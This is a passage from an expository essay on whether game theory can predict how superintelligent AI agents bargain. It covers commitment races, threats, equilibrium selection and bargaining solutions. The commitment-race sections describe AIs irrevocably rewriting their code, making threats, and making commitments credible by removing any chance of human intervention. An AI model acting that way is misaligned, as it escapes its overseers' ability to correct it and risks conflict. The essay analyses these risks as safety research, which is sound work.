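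Restricting the programs therefore shrinks the set, but mainly by removing the better outcomes. All four rows allow infinitely many payoff combinations, and all four allow both players to fight. The loss can be larger in other games. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates who can divide 30 gold pieces equally if none of them betrays the rest. Simulation-based programs can sustain the equal division if they share random numbers. Without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs that always finish running cannot sustain it, because a pirate whose program betrays the others with probability 3/4 would get more than 10 pieces on average, however the others respond.

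### Private information

So far the players have known everything about each other except which commitments they would make. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adds private information, which is a common explanation for wars between rational states. In its example, two countries are on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 offers a division without knowing whether country 2's army is strong or weak. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little to satisfy a strong country 2, which then goes to war.

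Country 2 could let inspectors verify its strength, but they would also learn the location of a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could then attack. So being able to disclose the truth is not enough to prevent the war. DiGiovanni and Clifton add devices that disclose information only to players who have chosen suitable devices themselves. Country 2 can then admit inspectors on the condition that country 1 has committed to an agreed division and to not attacking the weak point.

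Under the folk theorem for games with conditional disclosure, every payoff combination that is feasible and "interim individually rational" can arise in equilibrium. Payoffs are interim individually rational if each player, knowing their own secrets but not the others', expects at least as much as they could get if all the others punished them. An earlier folk theorem without conditional disclosure also required payoffs to be incentive compatible, meaning that no player could gain by lying about their secrets. Conditional disclosure removes this requirement, so the set of equilibrium outcomes grows.

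The larger set includes every efficient outcome, so there is always an equilibrium without a wasteful war. It also includes war, because countries that decline to use the devices are back in the original game. Mutual transparency and binding commitments can remove secrecy and mistrust, two standard obstacles to a peaceful settlement, but they do not determine which division the parties will agree on or whether they will agree at all.

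### When seeing less allows fewer outcomes

Complete transparency may also be impractical, since it requires agents to reveal their source code or their whole strategy. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) considers agents that see only one number, a measure of how similar their policies are. If any measure is allowed, the folk theorem holds, meaning that each individually rational outcome is an equilibrium under some measure.

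The set is usually much smaller with one measure. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, each policy cooperates if the difference it observes is below its threshold. That difference is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise. A player who lowers their threshold to defect more often also makes the policies less similar, so the other player's policy defects more often too. In equilibrium, both players therefore choose the same threshold, or both always defect.

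The paper proves a uniqueness result for symmetric games in which each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff regardless of what the other does. If the measure of similarity meets some intuitive conditions, only one equilibrium is Pareto efficient among all the equilibria, and it treats both players equally. This gives the players an obvious equilibrium to choose, though worse ones such as mutual defection remain. The theorem does not apply to the fight or relinquish game, where fighting is worth 10 more than relinquishing if the other player relinquishes but only 2 more if the other fights. It also does not cover agents with different capabilities or resources, since their game would not be symmetric.

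In *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, Kuhle (2026) obtains a stronger selection result from a different kind of observation. Two hunters can each prepare to hunt a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which either can catch alone. Both do best if they hunt the stag together, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone does worst. Before acting, each gets an imperfect look at the other's equipment and can insist on starting again, which causes some delay. The hunt goes ahead only when both are content to proceed.

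Both hunters always preparing for the hare is an equilibrium, but it is unstable if they occasionally make mistakes, because a hunter can keep preparing for the stag and wait until the other brings stag-hunting equipment. Suppose that the payoffs are 4 for catching the stag together, 3 for hunting hare while the other hunts the stag, 2 for both hunting hare and 1 for hunting the stag alone. If the other hunter brings the wrong equipment 1% of the time and observation is almost perfect, waiting is better than settling for the hare when δ is above about 0.99. As observation improves and delay reduces the payoffs less, the probability that the two end up hunting the stag approaches 1 in every equilibrium.

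Kuhle contrasts this with models in which players observe each other's strategies, which usually produce a folk theorem. Kuhle's hunters see only what the other has prepared and cannot commit to a response. This suggests that conditional commitment creates the many equilibria, rather than transparency itself. But Kuhle's result depends on each hunter's power to stop the hunt. If either can force it to go ahead without penalty, all the equilibria of the original game return. The hunters also agree about which outcome is best, so waiting for the other to prepare for it helps them both. In a dispute over territory, each side would be waiting for the other to prepare to give way.

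### Commitment races

In all the models of commitment above, the players choose their commitments without seeing each other's choice. If one player commits visibly before the other, the order may determine the outcome. Suppose two agents must divide a resource, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100%. If neither sees the other's demand first, every exact division is an equilibrium. But if one agent irrevocably demands 90% and the other finds out before making its own demand, the second agent can do no better than take the remaining 10%. The order of commitment then selects one of infinitely many equilibria, and the one it selects strongly favours the agent that committed first.

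This gives each agent a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their actions will want to commit as early as possible, perhaps before they have thought carefully about the commitment. They give in to credible threats, because resisting would be worse for them, and they threaten anyone they expect to give in. "Early" here mainly means before an agent learns, or works out, what the other has committed to, rather than early in time. An agent that knows about an opponent's commitment has to take it into account, so ignorance can be an advantage.

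If both agents hurry, each can commit before learning what the other has done. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out, and neither can then back down. This is miscoordination, since demanding 60% would have worked against an opponent who asked for 40%. In Kokotajlo's version, two AIs each resolve to punish bullying. They have different standards of fairness, so they disagree about what counts as bullying, and when they meet years later they go to war.

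Kokotajlo does not consider such disasters the default outcome, but gives several reasons why they might be more likely among AIs than among people. People can rarely bind themselves for life, whereas an AI might do so by changing its code. A powerful AI may also have less to fear from retaliation or from a reputation for making threats. Hammond and colleagues add that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand over decisions to AI agents. They also note that commitment can make extortion more effective. For example, a ransomware attacker can demand more if they can make a binding promise to restore the victim's data.

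The prediction changes if commitments do not last forever. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), both negotiators can commit to offers, but each commitment lapses at a random time. They first commit to incompatible offers, then agree once one of the commitments lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms are. The model gives a unique prediction about both the delay and the division.

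The uniqueness result holds for Markov perfect equilibria, in which behaviour depends only on the current situation, not on how the players reached it. This rules out the punishments for past behaviour that support the many equilibria of repeated games. The model therefore gives a definite prediction for negotiators who ignore the past and whose commitments lapse at a known rate. Superintelligent agents may not fit this description. For example, an agent able to rewrite itself permanently might make commitments that never lapse.

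### Would a superintelligence avoid the race?

Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early could lead even agents far more capable than humans to commit before they are wise enough to see the danger and choose more sensible commitments. The agents would all benefit from learning more before anyone commits, but each can gain by committing slightly before the others.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), denies that this time pressure exists. An agent can avoid looking at its opponent's commitments, or simulating the opponent, until it has finished thinking about its own. Both sides can then take as long as they like and arrive at moderate demands. If the demands still overlap a little, the post proposes limiting the damage by having each side destroy part of what the other gets, in proportion to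 its own shortfall.

In the post's example, each side demands 51% of a pie and will let the other have only 49%. Each also destroys a further 0.5% of the pie for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. Destruction by one side reduces the other's share, which leads the other to destroy more, until both end up with 47%. Demands that exceed the pie by 2% therefore cost 6% of it, which is bad but not disastrous.

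The scheme works much less well when the demands overlap more. If both sides demand D per cent and follow the same rule, each ends up with 200 − 3D per cent. Two demands of 60 per cent, as in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, would leave each side with 20 per cent and destroy the other 60 per cent of the resource. If both demanded two thirds, nothing would be left. The proposal therefore relies on the two sides making similar estimates of what the other will accept, which is the coordination problem it was meant to solve.

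Within four days, the post's author had found another potentially fatal flaw. Suppose an agent resolves to resist all threats, except those from an opponent that became completely inflexible before it could have known about this exception. The exception saves the agent from pointless fights and, by definition, does not encourage anyone to become inflexible. But if agents generally make such exceptions, an opponent that unthinkingly commits to an extreme demand will get its way, and the race to commit first resumes. The author now claims only that the scheme might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

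Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, also expects that sufficiently capable agents would have a solution. He suggests that an agent should refuse an unfair demand just often enough that the opponent would do better by making a fair one. Suppose $10 is at stake and the agent considers $5 each fair. If the opponent demands $6, the agent agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The opponent then expects slightly less than the $5 it could have had by asking for an even split. The agent does not have to commit first, because the policy works no matter when the agent learns of the demand.

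This removes the reward for excessive demands, provided that the opponent understands the policy and cares about its expected payoff. It does not help against an opponent that has already locked in a demand of $6 on the assumption that others will yield. Two agents that both follow the policy can also still end up in conflict. If one sincerely considers $6 its fair share and the other considers $5 fair, they will fail to agree slightly more than one time in six. That is far better than certain conflict, and the probability of failure shrinks as their views of fairness get closer.

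Another possible solution is to make commitments revocable. Each AI could demand 60% but withdraw its demand if it verifies that the other has made an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that an AI may prefer an unconditional demand, because an opponent who knows the AI will back down can safely demand more.

Suppose each agent can make its demand of 60% either firm or revocable. If both demands are revocable, the agents settle on 50% each. If only one is firm, the agent making it gets 60% and the other gets 40%. If both are firm, they fight and get nothing. This is a game of Chicken, so the agents again face more than one equilibrium, with one favouring the first agent and another favouring the second. An agent does better with a firm demand if it thinks the chance that the other's is revocable is above 80%. If both agents are that confident, both make firm demands and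 they fight.

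## Whether principles of rationality can single out one equilibrium

There may be a correct way to play every game, including bargaining games, that people have not yet found. Superintelligent agents might all find it, just as two mathematicians who work separately on the same problem will reach the same answer if both are good enough. They might also expect one another to have found it. Each would then know what the others were going to do, and it would no longer matter that repetition and commitment allow so many equilibria.

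Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, traces an argument of this kind to John Nash, who assumed in 1950 that a rational prediction should be unique, that the players should be able to use it, and that knowing it should not give any of them a reason to deviate. The last condition means that the prediction must be a Nash equilibrium. But van Damme points out that the argument makes sense only if the theory also selects a single equilibrium in games that have several.

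In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to build a theory that gives every player one strategy in every game. Players who knew the theory had to have no reason to deviate from it, and its answer had to depend only on the game's mathematical structure, not on the players' history or culture. If the theory were correct, agents with nothing in common except their rationality could coordinate.

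These requirements can lead to bad outcomes. In Bach or Stravinsky, the players' positions mirror each other, so a theory based on structure alone cannot favour either composer. It has to select the wasteful equilibrium in which both players randomise, so two agents following it would go to different concerts more often than not.

Plausible principles can also contradict each other. Suppose the Bach lover turns down a sure payoff of 1.5 in order to play Bach or Stravinsky. The Bach lover could get at most 1 by going to Stravinsky, so the Stravinsky lover might infer that the Bach lover is heading for Bach, and go there too. Game theorists call this forward induction. Harsanyi and Selten's theory rules out the inference, because the remaining game is the same symmetric game as before and must have the same solution. Under their theory, the Stravinsky lover would have to conclude that turning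 down 1.5 was a mistake. Van Damme, who discusses a similar example, considers both views coherent.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten compare equilibria in two main ways, which can conflict. In the following stag hunt, a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
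| Player 1 hunts hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The equilibrium in which both hunt the stag is payoff dominant, meaning that both hunters do better in it than in the other equilibrium. But hunting the stag is risky. If p is the chance that the other hunter goes for the stag, hunting stag yields 4p on average and hunting hare yields 3p + 2(1 − p), so the stag is the better choice only if p is above two thirds.

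Risk dominance takes this into account. For each equilibrium in a game of this size, one multiplies what each player would lose by being the only one to switch away from it. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. A hunter loses 1 by switching alone from stag to hare, and 2 by switching alone from hare to stag. The products are 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 2 × 2 = 4 for hare, so hunting hare is risk dominant.

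Harsanyi and Selten derived this measure from four axioms. One requires the comparison to depend only on which action is best against each strategy the other player might use. Payoff dominance violates this axiom. Suppose each hunter receives an extra 3 whenever the other hunts hare. Neither hunter can affect their own bonus, so the best replies stay the same. But each hunter now gets 5 if both hunt hare and still gets 4 if both hunt the stag, so the payoff-dominant equilibrium has changed.

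When the two criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten give priority to payoff dominance. Van Damme does not find their reasons compelling and notes that they acknowledged this in the book's postscript. In 1995, Harsanyi proposed a new theory that did not use payoff comparisons, and under it players would hunt hare in this game. Because one of the programme's founders changed his mind about its central example, it is hard to be confident that all rational agents would settle on the same answer.

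### The procedure applied to 1,500 games

Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, applied a slightly modified version of Harsanyi and Selten's procedure to 1,500 two-player games in which players choose numbers and may earn a bonus. The two players in each game are in identical positions, so Manning and Horton looked for symmetric equilibria, in which both use the same strategy. One game had 10,051 of them. Their program selected a single equilibrium in 1,487 games, of which 467 had only one symmetric equilibrium and 1,020 had several.

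The program selected a payoff-dominant equilibrium in 328 games and a risk-dominant one in 1,026, with some games counted in both figures. The second figure is slightly higher than the number of games with several symmetric equilibria, so it may include a few games that had only one.

It is therefore possible to write a rule that nearly always selects one equilibrium despite multiplicity, but part of the rule may be arbitrary. When two groups of equilibria tied exactly on risk dominance, Manning and Horton's program kept whichever it had found first. Van Damme explains a related problem with Harsanyi and Selten's original theory, which is that listing the same option twice can change which equilibrium the theory selects. Two agents could follow the same theory and still fail to coordinate because they had described the game differently.

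People did not reliably play the selected equilibria either. More than half of Manning and Horton's human subjects chose a number that no one would choose in the selected equilibrium. In the experiment in *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium*, one equilibrium was both payoff dominant and risk dominant, but only half the subjects chose its strategy. Superintelligent agents might follow the theory more closely, but each would first have to expect the others to use it rather than a rival theory.

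*Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) compares several rival principles for selecting an equilibrium. Suppose three hunters each choose between hunting hare, which gives a certain payoff of x, below 1, and hunting stag, which gives 1 if all three do it and 0 otherwise. Payoff dominance always selects the stag. Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance selects it if (1 − x)² is greater than x, which means x must be below about 0.38. In Carlsson and van Damme's own approach, each hunter sees the payoffs with a small error, and the stag is selected only if x is below 1/3. If x is 0.35, risk dominance therefore selects the stag and Carlsson and van Damme's approach selects the hare, although the two always agree when there are only two hunters.

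### Two ways to divide

Unlike the stag hunters, players who have to divide something usually disagree about which outcome is best. A bargaining problem consists of the payoffs the players could agree on and the payoffs they get if there is no deal. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one division for every such problem. Nash proposed the best-known solution in 1950, and Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed the main alternative in 1975.

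Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, sets out what the two have in common. Both satisfy three axioms:

- There is no other feasible deal that both players would prefer.
- If the problem is symmetric, both players get the same.
- Measuring a player's payoffs on a different scale does not change the deal.

Each solution follows from these axioms and one more. For the Nash solution, the extra axiom is independence, which means that if some deals become unavailable, but not the one the players would have chosen, they should still choose it. For the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, it is monotonicity, which means that if new deals become available but the most player 1 could get stays the same, player 2 should not end up worse off.

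The Nash solution maximises the product of the players' gains over having no deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most they could gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

Suppose two players each get 0 if they fail to agree, and the best available deals lie on straight lines from (0, 10) to (5, 10) and from there to (10, 0). The Nash solution is (5, 10), where the product of their gains is largest, at 50. Each player could gain at most 10, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them equal payoffs, about 6.7 each.

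The table below compares this problem with two others. In the first row, the best deals lie on a line from (0, 20) to (10, 0).

| Available deals | Nash solution | Kalai-Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
| All deals up to the line from (0, 20) to (10, 0) | 5, 10 | 5, 10 |
| The same, without those that give player 2 more than 10 | 5, 10 | 6.7, 6.7 |
| The deals in the second row, plus (10, 7) and mixtures with it | 10, 7 | 8.1, 8.1 |

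Halving player 2's payoffs makes the first problem symmetric, so the three shared axioms determine its solution. The second row removes only deals that neither solution had chosen. The Nash solution stays the same, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives player 2 over 3 less, which violates independence. The third row adds deals, and for any payoff to player 1, player 2 can get at least as much as before. Yet the Nash solution reduces player 2's payoff from 10 to 7, which violates monotonicity. Either result can seem unfair, and a player harmed by one of them can appeal to a respectable axiom.

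Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, applies the standard axioms for rational choice by an individual to the pair of players and finds that neither the Nash solution nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies them. The axioms lead instead to relative utilitarianism, which rescales each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and maximises their sum. If the best deals lie on a line from (0, 10) to (10, 2), relative utilitarianism gives (10, 2), the Nash solution gives (6.25, 5) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives about (5.6, 5.6).

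### Alternating offers

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model derives a division from how the players bargain, without axioms about what the division should be like. One player proposes a way to divide a pie, and the other accepts or refuses. A player who refuses makes the next proposal, and they take turns until they agree. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a player's eventual share by the discount factor δ.

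Any division can be a Nash equilibrium of this game, because a player can threaten to refuse anything less than a certain share. Subgame perfection rules out such empty threats and leaves only one division. Let M be the largest share that a proposer can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and m the smallest. A player who refuses an offer becomes the proposer in the next round, so refusing is worth at least δm and at most δM now. The current proposer can therefore get no more than 1 − δm, and can make sure of 1 − δM. It follows that

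M − m ≤ δ(M − m).

Since δ is below 1, this is possible only if M and m are equal. The proposer's share is then 1/(1 + δ), and the other player accepts at once. With a δ of 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53%.

If the players are not equally patient, the more patient one does better. If the player who makes the first offer has a discount factor of 0.99 and the other has a discount factor of 0.98, the first player gets 67% of the pie. Patience determines which division occurs in Rubinstein's model, whereas in a repeated game it makes more divisions possible.

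Rubinstein's players only exchange offers, and the game ends when they agree. If they also interact in other ways while they bargain, the folk theorem described by Abreu and Pearce applies and many divisions are possible again, as they are when players make their demands simultaneously. Slight doubts about what kind of opponent a player faces can also change the prediction. Rubinstein's result would therefore help predict how superintelligent agents divide things only if something made them bargain by his rules.

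### How strong is the case for the Nash solution?

The best evidence for a single right answer may be that quite different approaches lead to the Nash solution. In Rubinstein's model, the agreement between equally patient players approaches it as the time between offers shrinks. Nash arrived at it a second time in 1953 by slightly perturbing a game in which both players make demands at once. Harsanyi and Selten's procedure selects it when players must all name the same deal or get nothing.

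According to van Damme, the wish to obtain the Nash solution was an important guide for Harsanyi and Selten when they developed their theory, so this agreement is not independent support for that solution. The approaches also disagree about some simple cases. Suppose two people are dividing a dollar, and one of them will get 20 cents elsewhere if they don't reach a deal. The Nash solution gives that person 60 cents of the dollar, while Harsanyi and Selten's theory gives them 50 because it ignores outside options worth less than 25 cents.

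Small changes in procedure can also change which solution the players reach. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, describe a procedure that leads to the Nash solution if players cannot revise their claims and to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if they can revise them freely. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks which division a society can most easily sustain as a norm when people can break it at a cost. The answer may be either of these solutions or an equal split of the money, depending on assumptions about technology. Predicting the division would therefore require facts of this kind about the agents' situation, which do not follow from their rationality.

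### Bargaining over the rule

In the problem where the Nash solution is (5, 10) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is (6.7, 6.7), player 1 prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and player 2 prefers the Nash solution. If each insists on the rule that favours them, player 1 demands 6.7 and player 2 demands 10. No available deal meets both demands, so they get nothing. The table below shows what happens if each player can either insist on their preferred rule or accept the other's, and then demands their share under the rule they chose.

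| | Player 2 insists on Nash | Player 2 accepts Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 insists on Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0, 0 | 6.7, 6.7 |
| Player 1 accepts Nash | 5, 10 | 5, 6.7 |

This is another game of Chicken. Player 1 does better by insisting if the chance that player 2 will give in is above three quarters. Player 2 does better by insisting if the chance that player 1 will give in is above two thirds. If both are that confident, both insist and there is no deal, even though each is correctly applying a reasonable theory of fair division.

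The regress that Torges calls "incompatibility problems all the way down" begins here. The players could, for example, try to settle the choice in the table by risk dominance. The product of their losses from deviating is about 16.7 if both use the Nash solution and 11.1 if both use the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Risk dominance therefore selects the Nash solution, which gives player 1 a reason to reject risk dominance.

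Economists have studied bargaining over rules, which they call meta-bargaining. Each player names a bargaining solution, and a fixed mechanism turns the two solutions into one division. Van Damme designed a mechanism in 1986 under which only the Nash solution is an equilibrium choice. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) reached the same result with a mechanism that works for any number of players and lets them name any solution. If agents already shared one of these mechanisms, the regress would end.

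But other mechanisms select other solutions. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) improves on a mechanism by Youngsub Chun under which players choose only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies Chun's mechanism differently, so that the only equilibrium choice is the egalitarian solution, which gives both players equal gains. This supports Torges's argument, because choosing a mechanism is much the same as choosing a solution, and players who disagree about one will have reason to disagree about the other.

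But the regress need not end in conflict. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) proposes a procedure for players who favour different solutions. It improves the no-deal payoffs step by step until they approach an efficient deal. In a simple version applied to the example, both solutions give player 1 at least 5 and player 2 at least 6.7, so the players could treat (5, 6.7) as settled and bargain only over the rest. The best remaining deals lie on a straight line, so the two solutions now coincide at about (5.8, 8.3).

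This version rewards extreme claims. If player 1 pretends to believe in a rule that gives player 1 everything, and player 2 honestly applies the Nash solution at every step, the outcome approaches (10, 0). To prevent this, the players would have to agree in advance on which rules count as reasonable.

### Could agents reason their way out?

Agents might find it easier to agree on a rule before they know whom it will favour. If each is equally likely to be in either position in the example, the Nash solution is worth 7.5 to each on average and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution 6.7, so both would choose the Nash solution. Torges makes a similar point about AI developers, who have less to argue about because they know so little about how an agreement would affect them. Such uncertainty is less likely to help superintelligent agents, who would probably know more about their own position.

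Torges allows that agents might try to reason their way to a shared rule. They could agree on much of it, since the two main solutions share three of their four axioms, but the fourth is the point in dispute. Training may also have given an agent a strong preference for one rule before it has thought about the matter.

A 1996 theorem by Henk Norde and colleagues, which van Damme describes, makes the search for axioms look even harder. It concerns a requirement called consistency. Suppose a theory recommends a strategy to every player in a game, and some players are committed to following it. The others then face a smaller game among themselves, and consistency requires that the theory's recommendations to them also be a solution of that smaller game.

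A theory that meets this consistency requirement and always recommends some equilibrium cannot rule out any Nash equilibrium. Norde and colleagues show that, for any Nash equilibrium of any game, one can construct a larger game that contains the first and has only this equilibrium. The theory must recommend it in the larger game, so by consistency it must also accept it in the smaller one.

Harsanyi and Selten could avoid this result only by giving up full consistency. Superintelligent agents could do the same, and might discover a convincing reason to do so. But greater intelligence would not enable them to find a selection theory with all the properties one might want, because the theorem shows that no such theory exists.

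Rationality may single out one equilibrium more easily when the agents are very similar. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that software is easy to copy, so an AI agent may well meet a near-copy of itself and expect it to make the same choice. In the stag hunt, such an agent would compare a payoff of 4 if both hunt the stag with 2 if neither does, and so hunt the stag. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is valid, because one agent's choice does not cause the other's.

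Even if this reasoning is valid, it works only when the players should do the same thing. In the fight-or-relinquish game, they do best when one fights and the other relinquishes, and copies cannot reliably arrange that without a shared coin toss. Superintelligent agents built by rivals, with different resources and goals, might not be similar enough to reason this way.

### Talk before play

Agents could also talk to each other. In 1990, Robert Aumann argued that this would not help in the stag hunt. A hunter who intends to hunt the stag wants the other to hunt it too, because that raises the first hunter's payoff from 0 to 4. A hunter who intends to hunt hare also wants the other to hunt the stag, because that raises the hare hunter's payoff from 2 to 3. Either kind of hunter would therefore promise to hunt the stag, so the promise is no evidence of what they will do.

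In Bach or Stravinsky, a promise is more informative, because a player who is going to Bach wants the other player to go there too. But each player would like to announce their own favourite, so by talking they may only repeat their original disagreement.

Economists who study long-term relationships have had trouble modeling bargaining talk in a way that affects the outcome. *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts* (Miller and Watson, 2023) finds that features meant to represent bargaining in earlier models do not change the set of equilibrium payoffs, so those models' predictions depend on which equilibrium the analyst picks.

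*A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining* (Miller and Watson, 2013) offers an alternative in which the players negotiate over how to continue a repeated game. Two axioms let them meaningfully discuss departing from their existing plan. Under a third, what they do after talks fail cannot depend on how the talks failed, so refusing an offer leaves a player no worse off than having an offer refused. For every discount factor, some equilibria satisfy these axioms, and all of those give the players the same total payoff.

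This narrows the possibilities considerably. If the players in repeated fight or relinquish can also pay each other, and δ is at least 1/4, their payoffs must total 10 per round, the most the game allows, and permanent fighting is no longer an equilibrium.

Every division from 8:2 to 2:8 is still possible, because the outcome depends on what the players expect to happen if talks fail. If they expect that both will fight in that round and divide equally afterwards, equally strong bargainers agree on 5 each. If they expect player 2 to relinquish whenever talks fail, player 1 can get as much as 8.

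In other games, even patient players may fall short of the highest total, depending on the game and how they bargain. Miller and Watson also assume that players who negotiate will agree on whatever is best for them jointly, given what they can enforce. Their result therefore gives some reason to expect less waste from agents who can negotiate successfully, but it cannot show that superintelligent agents would negotiate successfully.

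## How outcomes depend on prior and higher-order beliefs

In Miller and Watson's model, negotiators divide the gains according to what they expect to happen if talks fail. Rationality alone does not determine this expectation, because every agent has to start with some beliefs about its counterpart, and agents that reason equally well can start with different ones.

Game theorists represent private knowledge by giving each player a type, which contains everything that only that player knows, such as the strength of its army or whether its threats are binding. The standard approach also assumes a common prior: before learning their own types, all players assign the same probabilities to every combination of types. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each type of each player does as well as it can on average, given this prior and the other players' strategies.

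Clifton doubts that AI systems from different developers would share a prior unless the developers arranged it. An AI system's beliefs may be a complicated property of a neural network, many different priors may be reasonable, and it is hard to learn about another agent's private information by watching how that agent behaves. Clifton calls the task of giving agents compatible starting beliefs the prior selection problem.

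### A threat nobody wants to carry out

Clifton illustrates the problem with a threatener who demands resources from a target. The target does not know whether the threatener can bind itself to carry out the threat or is bluffing. Carrying out the threat is the worst outcome for both, so a threatener who can bind itself will do so only if it expects the target to give in.

Suppose the target would lose 20 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out. If it assigns probability q to the threat being binding, its expected loss from refusing is 100q, so it gives in only if q is above 0.2. The threatener has to guess q, and the outcome depends on both that guess and the actual value of q.

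| Threatener's guess about q | Target's actual q | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | The threatener makes a binding threat and the target gives in |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | The threatener makes a binding threat, the target refuses, and both suffer the worst outcome |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | The threatener makes no binding threat, though the target would have given in |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | The threatener makes no binding threat |

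In the second row, each side does the best it can given its beliefs. The target may be right to be sceptical, since bluffers may really be common. The threatener is wrong about the target's credence, which is an error in a higher-order belief (a belief about what another player believes). This row can't occur under a common prior, because the threatener would then know the target's credence. With a shared prior of 0.3, the target gives in, and with one of 0.1, the threatener makes no binding threat.

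The threatener needs to know the target's credence, but the two need not share a prior. If the threatener knew that the target's credence was 0.1, it would not make the threat, even if it disagreed with that credence. A commenter on Clifton's post similarly argues that the prior selection problem is one instance of not knowing everything about the other player.

A common prior does not always prevent conflict. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, the two countries can go to war even if they agree on the probability that the army is strong.

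Agents might try to agree on a prior before a dangerous encounter, but the choice affects how much each gets. The target prefers a shared prior of 0.1, under which it keeps its 20, and the threatener prefers 0.3. If they agreed to average their reported credences, a target whose real credence was 0.3 could report 0 and bring the average down to 0.15. Clifton suggests that developers could instead agree in advance on a way to measure how well different credences fit the data that both agents have seen. This would give the agents less opportunity to lie, although two agents meeting for the first time might have little relevant data. They might also disagree about which game they are playing.

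### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

The threatener's mistake is only one step removed from the facts, but much more remote beliefs can matter just as much. Weinstein and Yildiz illustrate this in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* with a version of Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 e-mail game. Two players can each attack a common enemy or hold back. In fair conditions, their payoffs are as follows.

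| | Player 2 attacks | Player 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 attacks | 0.4, 0.4 | −0.6, 0 |
| Player 1 holds back | 0, −0.6 | 0, 0 |

If it is common knowledge that conditions are fair, it is an equilibrium for both players to attack and also for both to hold back, as in a stag hunt. Now suppose that conditions are equally likely to be fair or bad, and that in bad conditions an attacker gets 0.8 less than the table shows, so attacking is a mistake whatever the other player does. Only player 1 sees the conditions. If they are fair, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer, and each computer automatically replies to every message it receives. Each message has a 50% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost.

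If player 2 has received nothing, there is a two-thirds chance that conditions are bad, so player 2 holds back. Next consider a player 1 who knows that conditions are fair but has received no reply. There is a two-thirds chance that the first message never arrived, in which case player 2 is holding back. Attacking would therefore bring player 1 at most

⅓ × 0.4 − ⅔ × 0.6 ≈ −0.27.

Player 1 does not attack either. A player 2 who has received one message but no answer to the reply faces the same calculation, and so does either player after receiving more messages. As a result, neither player attacks, however many messages get through.

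We can instead replace the bad conditions with excellent ones, in which an attacker gets 0.8 more than the table shows and should attack whatever the other player does. A player 2 who has received nothing attacks, because conditions are probably excellent. A player 1 who has sent a message and received no reply therefore expects at least ⅔ × 0.4 − ⅓ × 0.6 ≈ 0.07 from attacking, and so attacks too. The same reasoning applies after each further message, so everyone attacks.

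In both versions, a player who has counted twenty messages knows that conditions are fair, knows that the other player knows this, and so on for twenty steps. Yet rational players always hold back in one version and always attack in the other. The difference is due to a possibility that both players have ruled out, and that each knows the other has ruled out.

Weinstein and Yildiz proved in 2007 that this pattern is general. In any game with finitely many actions, and for any finite description of what the players believe, a slight change in one player's beliefs can make any of that player's rationalizable actions the only rationalizable one. Their result, which they call a structure theorem, also shows that situations with several rationalizable actions lie on the borders between regions in which only one action is rationalizable.

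In almost every fully specified situation near the original game, theory predicts a unique outcome. But these predictions differ between neighbouring situations, and an analyst may be unable to tell which one the players are in, so multiplicity can reflect the analyst's uncertainty about the situation.

Carlsson and van Damme's case for risk dominance relies on players seeing the payoffs with a small error. Weinstein and Yildiz weaken this case by pointing out that the result depends on the kind of error. If the players also see a public signal, a good enough signal can make both attack and a bad enough one can make both hold back, even when their private information is much more accurate.

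### The unrefinable folk theorem

*Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2012) extended this work to games that can go on forever, including repeated games. The proof can start from any Nash equilibrium. In repeated fight or relinquish, for example, it can start from the equilibrium in which players take turns and punish deviations by fighting forever. The example uses a series of players with the following beliefs.

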